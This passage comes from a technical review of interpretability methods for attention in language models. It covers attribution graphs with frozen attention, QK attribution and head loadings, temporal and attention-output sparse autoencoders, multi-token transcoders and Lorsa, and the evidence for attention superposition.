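In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer Anthropic research model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers. The nodes of a graph are the active latents, the token embeddings, the output logits and "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ measures how much $s$ adds to $t$'s input.

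This number is only well defined if influences add up. Suppose the input of $t$ were the product of two earlier latents with values 2 and 3. Removing either one would remove the whole 6, so their separate effects would sum to 12. In a linear system this cannot happen. The transcoder already replaces the nonlinear MLP layers with latents, so the remaining obstacles are the attention patterns and the scale factors in LayerNorm. Ameisen and colleagues record both on the prompt and treat them as constants. If $z_s$ is the activation of $s$, the edge and the total input of $t$ are then

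$$E_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad \text{input}_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every route from the decoder directions of $s$ to the encoder direction of $t$. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through the OV circuits of one or more heads, each multiplied by its recorded attention weight. One backward pass gives all the edges into a latent.

The graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes add back everything the transcoder missed. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder and ran it without error nodes, letting the attention heads compute their own patterns. With their largest transcoder, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts.

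Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) still used frozen attention in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, which studies Gemma-3-4B, a model that accepts images as well as text. An image enters the language model as 256 tokens, so only attention can carry visual information to the words. Their graphs trace that information but do not explain why a word attended to one part of the image. The researchers also plotted attention maps, but these show attention in the separate image encoder, not in the language model.

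Such graphs can still reveal latents that matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and notes that the edges are exact only for the given attention patterns and scale factors. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model's graph contains latents for "accountant" that lead the model to write "an" instead of "a". When the researchers switched off such latents, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. The graph shows the main step here, from a planned noun to its article, without explaining the attention patterns.

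### The change that a frozen pattern hides

A head's output is the sum of $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ over the positions $j$ it can attend to. If the stream changes slightly, the product rule splits the change in the output into two parts:

$$d\,\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, dx_j \;+\; \sum_j dA_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The first sum is the change in what the head moves, which a frozen analysis keeps. The second is the change in where the head attends, which it drops. Inserting the derivative of the softmax turns the second sum into

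$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\big(W_{OV}\, x_j - \text{output}_i\big)\, ds_{ij}$$

Raising a position's attention score therefore pulls the head's output towards what that position supplies. The pull is weak if all positions supply nearly the same thing, or if the position receives almost no attention. It is also weak if the position already receives almost all the attention, because the output then already matches what it supplies. How much an analysis with fixed attention patterns misses thus varies between heads and between prompts.

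Suppose an attention head has two keys with equal scores, and their values along some output direction are 1 and 0. A feature at the first position raises that position's score by 2 without changing its value.

| | Attention to first key | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature present | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Feature removed, pattern frozen | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The feature moves the output from 0.50 to 0.88, but the analysis with frozen attention assigns it no effect and attributes the whole 0.88 to whatever gave the first position a value of 1. If both positions had a value of 1, the output would be 1 in every row, so freezing attention would hide no effect.

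Adding the missing derivative would correct this only roughly. When the scores start out equal, the derivative gives a change of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 2 = 0.5$, for an output of 1.00. The real output is lower because the softmax flattens out as one position gets most of the attention.

A graph by Ameisen and colleagues may contain an example of such a hidden effect. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly because it affects where heads attend, though they did not test this.

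Ameisen and colleagues tested many of their graphs by changing latents in the model and checking whether other latents and the output responded as predicted, but they also kept the attention patterns fixed at their original values in those experiments. In the two-key example, such an experiment would give the result in the last row of the table and appear to confirm the graph. They say that fixing the attention patterns makes the graphs essentially useless on many prompts, and that they focused on case studies in which attention was not the crux. The success of those case studies is therefore weak evidence of how often freezing attention matters.

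### Adding attention scores to the graph

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a way to fill this gap. It relies on the fact that the attention score, unlike the pattern, splits exactly into simple parts. An SAE writes the stream at position $i$ as a sum of components $c_i^a$. These are the active latents' directions multiplied by their activations, the SAE's bias, and the reconstruction error. Substituting this sum on both sides of the score gives

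$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b (c_i^a)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, c_j^b$$

Each term pairs one component of the query position with one of the key position. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution and list the terms by size. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that labelling the latents at the two positions separately would not show which keys matter to which queries.

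With 100 active latents at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms that pair two latents, far fewer than the 256 million possible pairs in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. The small Gemma 2 2B project *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* paired the latents of such a dictionary through both circuits of a layer and found the QK pairs harder to interpret than the OV pairs. Looking at one prompt at a time avoids some of this difficulty, since most latents are inactive.

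A model has many heads, so a researcher also needs to know which of them to examine. For this, Kamath and colleagues compute a "head loading", the amount that each head contributes to an edge. For an edge between latents with activations $z_s$ and $z_t$ and decoder directions $d_s$ and $d_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\text{loading}_h = z_s\, z_t\, \big(d_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

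where $A^{h}_{ts}$ is the attention that the head pays from the position of $t$ to the position of $s$. Suppose both activations are 1. A head whose OV circuit contributes 0.5 and which pays 0.8 of its attention to the source has a loading of 0.4. A head with a stronger OV effect of 2 but an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of only 0.2. Head loadings still treat the recorded pattern as given, and the explanation of the pattern comes from the QK attributions of the heads with high loadings.

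Head loadings are hard to compute in a graph made with transcoders because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can cross each layer through any one head or stay in the residual stream, which gives 17 options. Over ten layers, there are about two trillion possible routes, even without counting different token positions. A backward pass efficiently computes the sum of their contributions, but not how much each route contributes.

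Kamath and colleagues solved this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each path along an edge then passes through at most one head, although several heads can contribute to the same edge in parallel. They had also tried dictionaries that replace the attention layers and SAEs trained on attention outputs, but with both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Other groups have continued to work on dictionaries for attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own nodes.

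Because SAEs lack the fixed weights that transcoders provide across an MLP layer, the researchers have to estimate the connections across the layer from gradients. These estimates may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt at hand. The method therefore explains attention better than the original graphs do, but it explains MLP layers less clearly.

### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph computed with attention patterns held fixed shows a strong edge directly from the "Sally" latents on the first mention of the name to the "Sally" logit. This traces the output to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model copied that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this might even be a step backwards, because earlier methods had already traced such copying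 to induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs.

The attention scores show two stages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt", mostly because query-side latents for first names interact with key-side latents for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

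To test the second stage, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and scaled down the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the "Sally" token only in those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits could still copy "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. An analysis with frozen attention patterns would have predicted no change, since it leaves out every effect that reaches the output through the QK circuit.

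If the text says "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue", and the head's score for attending to "Sue" combines at least two independent matches with a general preference for names. Query-side latents for "Mary" interact with key-side latents for "the token after Mary", and latents for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The two matches are independent because the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

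Antonyms are a similar case. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). The frozen graph had edges from latents for smallness to latents for largeness, but did not show what caused the reversal. Using head loadings, the researchers traced these edges to a limited set of heads, whose attention scores depend on query-side latents for "opposite" and, to a lesser degree, on key-side latents for adjectives. When they suppressed the "opposite" latents, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to suggest synonyms of "petit", such as "faible" (weak).

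### A multiple-choice question

When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph computed with fixed attention patterns traces this answer to latents for the letter "B" and for the tokens that follow it. It does not show how the model chose B over A and C, which is the main step in the task.

Ameisen and colleagues found three latents by hand that fire on correct answers and affect the model's choice. They guessed that the model copies the letter "B" onto the answer "1945", marks that answer as correct, and then attends to the mark from the end of the prompt. But they could not rule out other mechanisms. For example, the model might attach the same ID vector to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend directly to the letter.

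The QK attributions are evidence that the "correct answer" mark plays a role. In the heads that carry the edges to the answer, key-side "correct answer" latents interact with query-side latents that signal a multiple-choice question, and with the query-side bias, which is the same on every token. These heads therefore always favour attention to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context is a multiple-choice question.

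In the intervention, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" latents on the key side for option B. In two further versions, they also strengthened these latents for option A or option C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. They were less able to explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" latents seem to depend on latents for 1945 as the end of the war and on latents for "end of World War II" in the question. But error nodes hide most of the input from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the computation further.

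### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers traced "Yes" back to "correct answer" latents, which receive input from a latent for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to latents for false statements, which receive input from a latent for discordant statements.

One step further back, the "plausible" and "discordant" latents both receive strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from generic noun latents. These inputs vary somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that would explain the opposite results. The clear difference is in which attention heads carry the input. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carry it in the yellow case, and discordance heads carry it in the red case.

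QK attribution explains why. The interaction of "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. For "red" and "banana", the effects are reversed. When either group attends to "banana", it writes its signal, match or mismatch, to the residual stream. The researchers had expected the model to recall the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

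They tested the explanation on the yellow prompt by strengthening one "red" latent and weakening one "yellow" latent in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer, and scaling several heads had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failed check can be enough to reject it.

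The same heads also seem to check sums. When the model has to confirm that 18 + 5 = 23, a query-side latent for numbers spaced five apart interacts with the "5" on the key side, which raises the scores of the concordance heads. If the problem has a 6 in place of the 5, the discordance heads respond instead. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

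Part of this behaviour is visible in the weights, without a dictionary. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. A direction with a positive eigenvalue raises the attention score when it is present in both the query and the key, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it. This suggests that these heads compare two tokens, and the latents show what they compare.

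### Competition, errors and compensating heads

A high score alone does not explain a high attention weight, because the softmax weight also depends on the scores at other positions. Suppose a multiple-choice question has three options with otherwise equal scores. One pair of latents adds 3 to the score of every option, and another pair adds 1 to the score of option B only, so B receives 58 percent of the attention. Removing the first pair's contribution would leave that share unchanged, because subtracting the same number from all scores does not change the softmax, while removing the second pair's would lower it to 33 percent. Yet ranking the contributions to B's score by size would put the first pair on top.

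Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, take this into account by measuring how much a contribution varies across positions. In the example, the standard deviation is 0 for the larger contribution and 0.47 for the smaller one. Their method, UNPACK, works without a trained dictionary. It splits attention scores into contributions from earlier heads, MLP layers and the token embeddings, and traces the credit for an answer back to the input. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names, UNPACK found all three connections between heads that earlier experiments had established, and identified whether each runs through the queries, the keys or the values. It can show which earlier head a contribution came from, but not what information that head contributed.

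QK attribution computes terms for every position, including negative terms that reduce attention. Nobody has yet automated the search for the terms that matter, so a person must look through them. The Aunt Sally analysis also ignores how far apart tokens are, although the model should usually favour the most recent aunt if a text mentions several.

Reconstruction errors limit QK attribution because any part of the residual stream that the SAE misses can contribute to the query, the key or both. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example from their earlier graphs, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph does not show what triggered the refusal. If an SAE reconstructed such text equally badly, its QK attributions would mostly be interactions with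 the part it failed to reconstruct.

Heads can also compensate for each other. If one head stops attending to a token, another in a later layer may start. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this is why they had to change so many heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect. Freezing patterns during an intervention can therefore make a group of heads look more important than it is in the running model. In the two-key example, frozen patterns instead made a feature appear to have no importance.

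Each of these accounts also rests on a handful of prompts in one model. The researchers name each head for what it does on those prompts, and do not expect that to be all it does. Ameisen and colleagues add that treating single heads as units may be misleading if a behaviour is spread over several.

### A missing explanation or the wrong features

The SAEs in these case studies were trained only to reconstruct the residual stream at each position, without information about where heads attend. They still contained latents for names of aunts, correct answers and the color yellow, and changing such latents in the QK circuits changed the model's behavior. The graphs built with frozen attention left out the interaction between latents at different positions. The cases therefore show that an analysis with frozen attention can miss the most important step of a computation, but they do not show that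 an SAE trained without information about attention contains the wrong features.

The frozen and repaired graphs have different latents because Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders and Kamath and colleagues switched to SAEs to keep track of the heads. Neither dictionary was trained on attention patterns, so the difference between them is not evidence about what such training would find.

The case studies do not establish that the latents are the right units either. Suppose a head attends from one coloured shape to another if their colours match, and that a match adds 4 to the score. For a red circle attending to a red square, a dictionary of properties explains the score with one pair of latents, "red" and "red". A dictionary of objects also explains it with one pair, "red circle" and "red square", which contributes the same 4. Removing the "red square" latent would stop the head from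 attending to the square, just as removing "red" would.

The difference between the two dictionaries appears only over many prompts. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, describing everything the head does takes 10 pairs of property latents, one for each colour. It takes 1,000 pairs of object latents, because each colour can occur with any of 10 shapes on the query side and any of 10 on the key side. Both dictionaries give the correct score on every prompt, but a researcher who studied a single prompt with the object latents would have no reason to suspect that the head ignores shape.

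## Features learned from what attention moves between tokens

An ordinary residual-stream SAE processes one token's vector at a time. By the middle layers, attention has added information from earlier tokens to that vector. The SAE can learn latents for this information, but its input doesn't identify which tokens the information came from. Some researchers have tried to address this by linking the latents at neighbouring tokens. Others decompose the attention layers, and their experiments come closest to testing whether a dictionary contains different features when it has to account for attention.

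### The assumption that tokens are independent

An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, and no term in it connects one token with another. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what this implies by rewriting the loss in terms of probabilities. Minimising the sum of the sparsity penalties $R(z_t)$ amounts to assuming that the latent activations $z_1$ to $z_T$ in a text of $T$ tokens have the joint probability

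$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(-\lambda R(z_t))$$

A product like this describes independent draws from one distribution. It implies that the latents at one token give no information about those at the next, and that tokens late in a text need no more latents than early ones.

Real activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position and found that the number grew steadily through the text. They also found that a combination of the vectors of 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's vector. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, like that of Gemma-2-2B, 500 random vectors would account for about 22 percent of another random vector by chance, and the rest of the overlap reflects content that the tokens share.

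The false assumption does not necessarily make the latents worse. If neighbouring tokens have similar vectors, the encoder will usually activate similar latents, and a latent for medical text can fire throughout a medical article. But if too few latents may be active, the SAE can switch abruptly from one latent to another between similar vectors. Suppose the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle and only one latent can fire at a time. The SAE then has to divide the circle into arcs, and two points on either side of a boundary share no latent, however close they are. Lubana and colleagues prove that such switches must occur if an SAE reconstructs the data well and the number of active latents does not exceed the local dimension of the data. They suspect that this is one source of feature splitting.

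Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D z^{\text{pred}}_t + D z^{\text{new}}_t$$

An attention operation computes the predictable part of a token's vector as a weighted average over earlier tokens, and an SAE encodes the remainder. Only the remainder has to be sparse. The researchers train this attention operation from scratch, so its weights are not those of the model's own heads. The operation uses the current token's vector to choose the weights in the average, so the "predictable" part is not predicted from earlier tokens alone.

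The method reconstructs the middle-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its normalised error on web text is 0.139, the same as that of the best ordinary SAE tested. Its predictable part mainly captures slow changes in the activations, and its new part mainly captures fast ones. Lubana and colleagues separated the two kinds of change and measured how similar each was to the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones, and the new part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so their codes reflect changes from token to token more than slow changes.

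One test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. The predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while the SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one. In another test, the model's input was a long random walk over a graph that linked unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car". A plot of the predictable codes reproduced the graph, while the SAE codes reproduced it only in part. Editing the last token's activations to match another word's place in the plot of predictable codes changed the model's predictions as the graph required for four of nine words. Edits based on the other codes did not work.

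Some of these results follow partly from the design. A weighted average over earlier tokens changes slowly whether or not the model uses it, and the predictable part need not be sparse, so it can carry information that an SAE has to drop. The edits are better evidence that the model uses the predictable part, although they failed for five of the nine words. At a late layer of a Llama model, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context to predict the next token. If so, the independence assumption might suit those layers, and the best training target could differ between layers of the same model.

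### Latents that persist from token to token

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and decoder but add an assumption about language, namely that the subject of a text changes slowly and its grammar quickly. They reserve a fifth of the latents for slow information and train these latents to be similar on adjacent tokens. In a batch of $N$ texts, with $z^{(i)}_t$ for the reserved latents at token $t$ of text $i$ and $s$ for cosine similarity, the extra loss is

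$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \log \frac{\exp s(z^{(i)}_t, z^{(i)}_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s(z^{(i)}_t, z^{(j)}_{t-1})}$$

plus a mirror image with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The denominator keeps the latents from simply being constant. With two texts, latents that are identical everywhere give a total loss of 1.39. If they match within each text but have a similarity of 0 between texts, the total falls to 0.63.

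On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and an ordinary SAE explained 76 percent, and machine-written descriptions of their latents were equally accurate. But simple classifiers that used the temporal SAE's latents were better than those that used the ordinary SAE's at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and almost as good at recognising parts of speech. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same activations almost equally well but differ in what information they make easy to find.

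The details of the assumption affect what these methods make easy to find. In Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one fewer than 25 positions back instead of its direct neighbour. Accuracy at telling which question a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10, and accuracy on the subject hardly changed.

Whether latents for concepts should vary smoothly at all is also debatable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that they often fire at scattered positions, and therefore trains on the average vector of a span of text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that a latent's past activations may help reconstruct later vectors. They did help, but shuffling them removed the gain, so it depended on the real order of the text.

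When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts together, some latents for the first text kept firing in the next one. The encoder receives only the current token's vector, so that vector must contain information about the earlier subject. However, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that temporal SAEs still learn to reproduce individual token vectors. They use regularities that attention leaves in the stream, but their training doesn't depend on which tokens the model's heads attended to or what later layers do with the result, so their latents are still features of the activations.

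### Decomposing the output of an attention layer

Researchers can get closer to attention by training an SAE on what the heads deliver. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, take each head's weighted average of values, before the output matrix, and place the averages of all the heads in a layer end to end. An ordinary SAE then learns to reconstruct this long vector. Since each head keeps its own section of the vector, the decoder direction of a latent shows how strongly each head contributes to it. For recorded attention patterns, the latent's input also splits exactly by head and source token:

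$$\text{input}_f = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w_{f,h} \cdot v^h_j)$$

Here $w_{f,h}$ is the part of the latent's encoder direction that belongs to head $h$. A researcher can therefore tell which earlier tokens activated the latent, but not why the heads attended to them.

Kissane and colleagues judged about 80 percent of the latents they sampled in GPT-2 small to be interpretable. Some fire on the local context, such as being inside a question, and others on the general subject, such as pets. Hundreds of induction latents each predict one particular token. For example, after "blackboard" has appeared, a latent for "board" fires the next time "black" appears.

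The latents also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer. One head's latents mostly fired when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text. To check this without an SAE, the researchers changed the first of two matching tokens. That head's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

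The best test of these latents used sentences in which John and Mary visit a store, John hands something to someone, and GPT-2 small should name the recipient as "Mary". Earlier researchers knew that the induction heads write a signal at the second "John" that helps later heads avoid copying that name. The signal seemed to encode the position of the first "John", but the researchers could not determine how. Kissane and colleagues switched off one attention layer's latents one at a time and found three that clearly mattered. All three fire on repeated names, depending on whether the name appeared earlier before or after "and".

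To test this without the SAE, they replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one version they changed the names and added text before the sentence and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 percent of its preference for the right name, on a scale where removing the outputs counts as zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43 percent.

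With the SAE, they had found a variable that the model uses and that earlier studies of the heads had missed. Franco and colleagues later found a related signal in the same model, for the second item of a pair, by using singular directions instead of a dictionary. Agreement between two different methods makes it less likely that the variable is a product of SAE training. But the attention layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an ordinary SAE trained on the residual stream might also have found a latent for the variable.

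### Learning the route together with the content

An attention-output SAE decomposes information after it has arrived. It is also possible to train an SAE on the value vectors of several heads, which contain what the heads could move before any pattern has been applied. The multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025, combines both ends of the movement. It takes in the residual stream at every token of a text and predicts the output of the attention layer:

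$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h m_{fh} A^h_{ij}\Big) z_f(x_j)$$

An encoder computes the activation $z_f$ of each latent $f$ at the source token $j$. A weighted sum of the model's recorded attention patterns then carries this activation to the destination token $i$, where the decoder adds the latent's direction $d_f$. Each latent has its own learned weights $m_{fh}$, which may be negative. An additional pattern that always attends to the current token allows a latent's activation to be used at its source token.

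A transcoder can combine attention patterns to describe how two heads jointly complete the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that handles both phrases must also promote "keep … in bay", but two heads can make the right predictions together. The first attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and promotes "mind". The second attends to "keep" only from "at", promotes "bay" and suppresses "mind". The transcoder can describe these heads with a "mind" latent and a "bay" latent. The "mind" latent uses the first head's pattern minus the second's, leaving only the attention from "in" to "keep". The "bay" latent uses only the second head's pattern.

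Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model. One interpretable latent attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another follows negative sentiment that is about to be reversed, and its output changes sign at the reversal. Induction latents rely mainly on known induction heads. Many latents attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, perhaps to detect changes, though the researchers do not know what this achieves.

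These transcoders borrow the model's attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learn new ones. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which has full-length queries and keys but a value of only one number:

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w^h_v \cdot x_j)$$

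Each small head writes $z^h_i$ times a single output direction, and only the heads with the largest activations contribute at a given token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. Groups of small heads share their queries and keys to save parameters. Giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions made the predictions much worse, which fits the poor results Jermyn and colleagues had with single-number pairs in QK diagonalisation.

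| Method | Input | Attention patterns | What one latent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | All heads' outputs at one token | Already applied by the model | A direction in what arrives |
| Value SAE | Several heads' values at one token | Not used | A direction in what heads could move |
| Multi-token transcoder | Residual stream at every token | Mixtures of the model's own | A source property, a route and an output direction |
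| Lorsa | Residual stream at every token | Learned | A small head with one output direction |

Lorsa recovers many behaviours already found in ordinary heads, including induction, counting upwards and attention sinks. It also shows how Llama-3.1-8B retrieves numbers for addition. For "36+62=", three small heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In 24 comparisons of how interpretable the units in a layer are, Lorsa did better than attention-output SAEs in six, worse in three and about equally well in the rest.

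If two tokens supply the same value, a head's output is the same however it divides its attention between them, so training on the output cannot determine the division. A small head that learns its own attention pattern may therefore predict correctly but attend differently from the model. Borrowed patterns avoid this problem. He et al. also report that most of the small heads never become active, and that Lorsa's errors are similar in size and direction to those of SAEs for the same layer. Capturing what both methods miss may require a different kind of dictionary.

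### Are behaviours spread over several heads?

Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa were partly a response to the attention superposition hypothesis, which holds that individual behaviours are spread over several heads and that each head takes part in several behaviours. If so, a head's attention pattern mixes unrelated behaviours, and studying it alone could be misleading.

To test the hypothesis, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the multi-token transcoder in which each latent had to use a single head. At the same error, its L0 was usually two to four times as high as the unrestricted version's. Its latents also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

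They then used value SAEs to look for behaviours spread over several layers. They trained one SAE on the values of layer 4, another on those of layer 10, and a third on both together, having chosen these layers for their clear induction heads. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active latents as the two separate SAEs combined. With the number of active latents (L0) held equal, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. The researchers took these comparisons as significant evidence of attention superposition and of attention features that extend over several layers, but asked readers to treat the results like early experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

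Neither comparison rules out simpler explanations. Suppose three heads all perform the same kind of induction, and each can be understood by itself. A latent that is allowed to combine heads can describe all three, whereas the restricted transcoder may need a separate latent for each. This duplication would raise L0 by about as much as Jermyn and colleagues observed, even without superposition.

The two-layer result has a similar alternative explanation. Much of the residual stream persists from layer 4 to layer 10, and the values in both layers are linear functions of it. If the same 50 properties of a token are visible in both sets of values, two separate SAEs use 100 active latents and a joint SAE uses 50, even if the heads in the two layers do unrelated things with those properties. The researchers also combined the normalised errors of the separate SAEs by adding them and dividing by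 $\sqrt{2}$. If these errors are fractions of the variance, and both layers vary equally, the sum should be divided by 2, so dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ makes the combined error look about 41 percent larger than it is.

Evidence from other methods is also ambiguous. He and colleagues report that about a quarter of Lorsa's units are spread over several of the model's heads. In Pythia-160M, a unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two heads. Both are induction heads, however, so this example again fits duplication. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. This does not require superposition either, because a head can write the output of each role to a different direction.

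In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they still suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which compared whole dictionaries and did not fully explain any single behaviour. A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are examined together. The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track line width do not qualify because each is interpretable on its own, even though they carry out a complex computation together.

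### Does attention change which features one finds?

If what a head moves is closely tied to where the head moves it, a dictionary that learns both together should find better units than one that learns only what is in the stream. Jermyn and colleagues compared the two approaches, using the latents of an ordinary SAE and those of a multi-token transcoder on the same texts. They moved each SAE latent through whichever head moved it most in a given text. The transcoder's latents were somewhat cleaner and easier to interpret. The comparison was not neutral, because the SAE's latents could use only one head at a time but could change heads from text to text, which the transcoder's could not.

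In a second experiment, the researchers let an SAE's encoder alone determine which latents were active, and trained a separate decoder to predict the attention output by moving each latent through one head. They compared this version with a transcoder that also used one head per latent but could adapt its encoder to the task. The SAE version did somewhat better at very low L0, where both had large errors, and about as well or substantially worse elsewhere. The latents it moved were also much harder to interpret, and often attended broadly or responded to several unrelated things. The researchers concluded that where a head attends and what it moves are probably coupled.

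An SAE for the residual stream has to describe everything in it, including information that no head in the layer moves, so the higher L0 does not by itself show that the SAE had the wrong features. If 100 latents are active on a token and the heads move only what 30 of them represent, a transcoder could use just those 30. The poor interpretability is harder to explain this way, though it could have come from requiring a single head to move latents that were never meant to be moved separately. Comparing the transcoder's encoder directions with the SAE's would show whether the transcoder had learned new features or selected from the old ones, but Jermyn and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

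The coloured shapes show how information about what attention moves could in principle change the features learned. Suppose one head moves only an object's colour, another moves only its shape, and they often attend to different objects. Training an SAE on the stream favours a "red circle" latent, because one latent can then replace two. The same is true of a value SAE trained on both heads, since it reconstructs the object's colour and shape together at the source. But a multi-token transcoder gives each latent one route and one output direction. Moving the colour from one object and the shape from another takes two latents in any case, so latents for whole objects would not reduce the number used. Twenty latents for colours and shapes would be enough, compared with 200 if the transcoder learned a separate colour latent and shape latent for each of the 100 objects.

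On a real model, attention-output SAEs helped less than Jermyn and colleagues had expected. They added the SAEs to attribution graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, which replace only the MLP layers. The new nodes showed the layer and token where attention had moved something, but the latents often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. An SAE that extended over several attention layers made the graphs somewhat simpler. These graphs still do not explain the attention patterns, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit for the basic result on tracing effects through transcoders.

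A multi-token transcoder can also model attention and MLP layers together if it is trained to predict the residual stream after both. When Jermyn and colleagues trained one this way, many latents attended only to the current token, as expected of latents that reproduce the MLP layer's computation.

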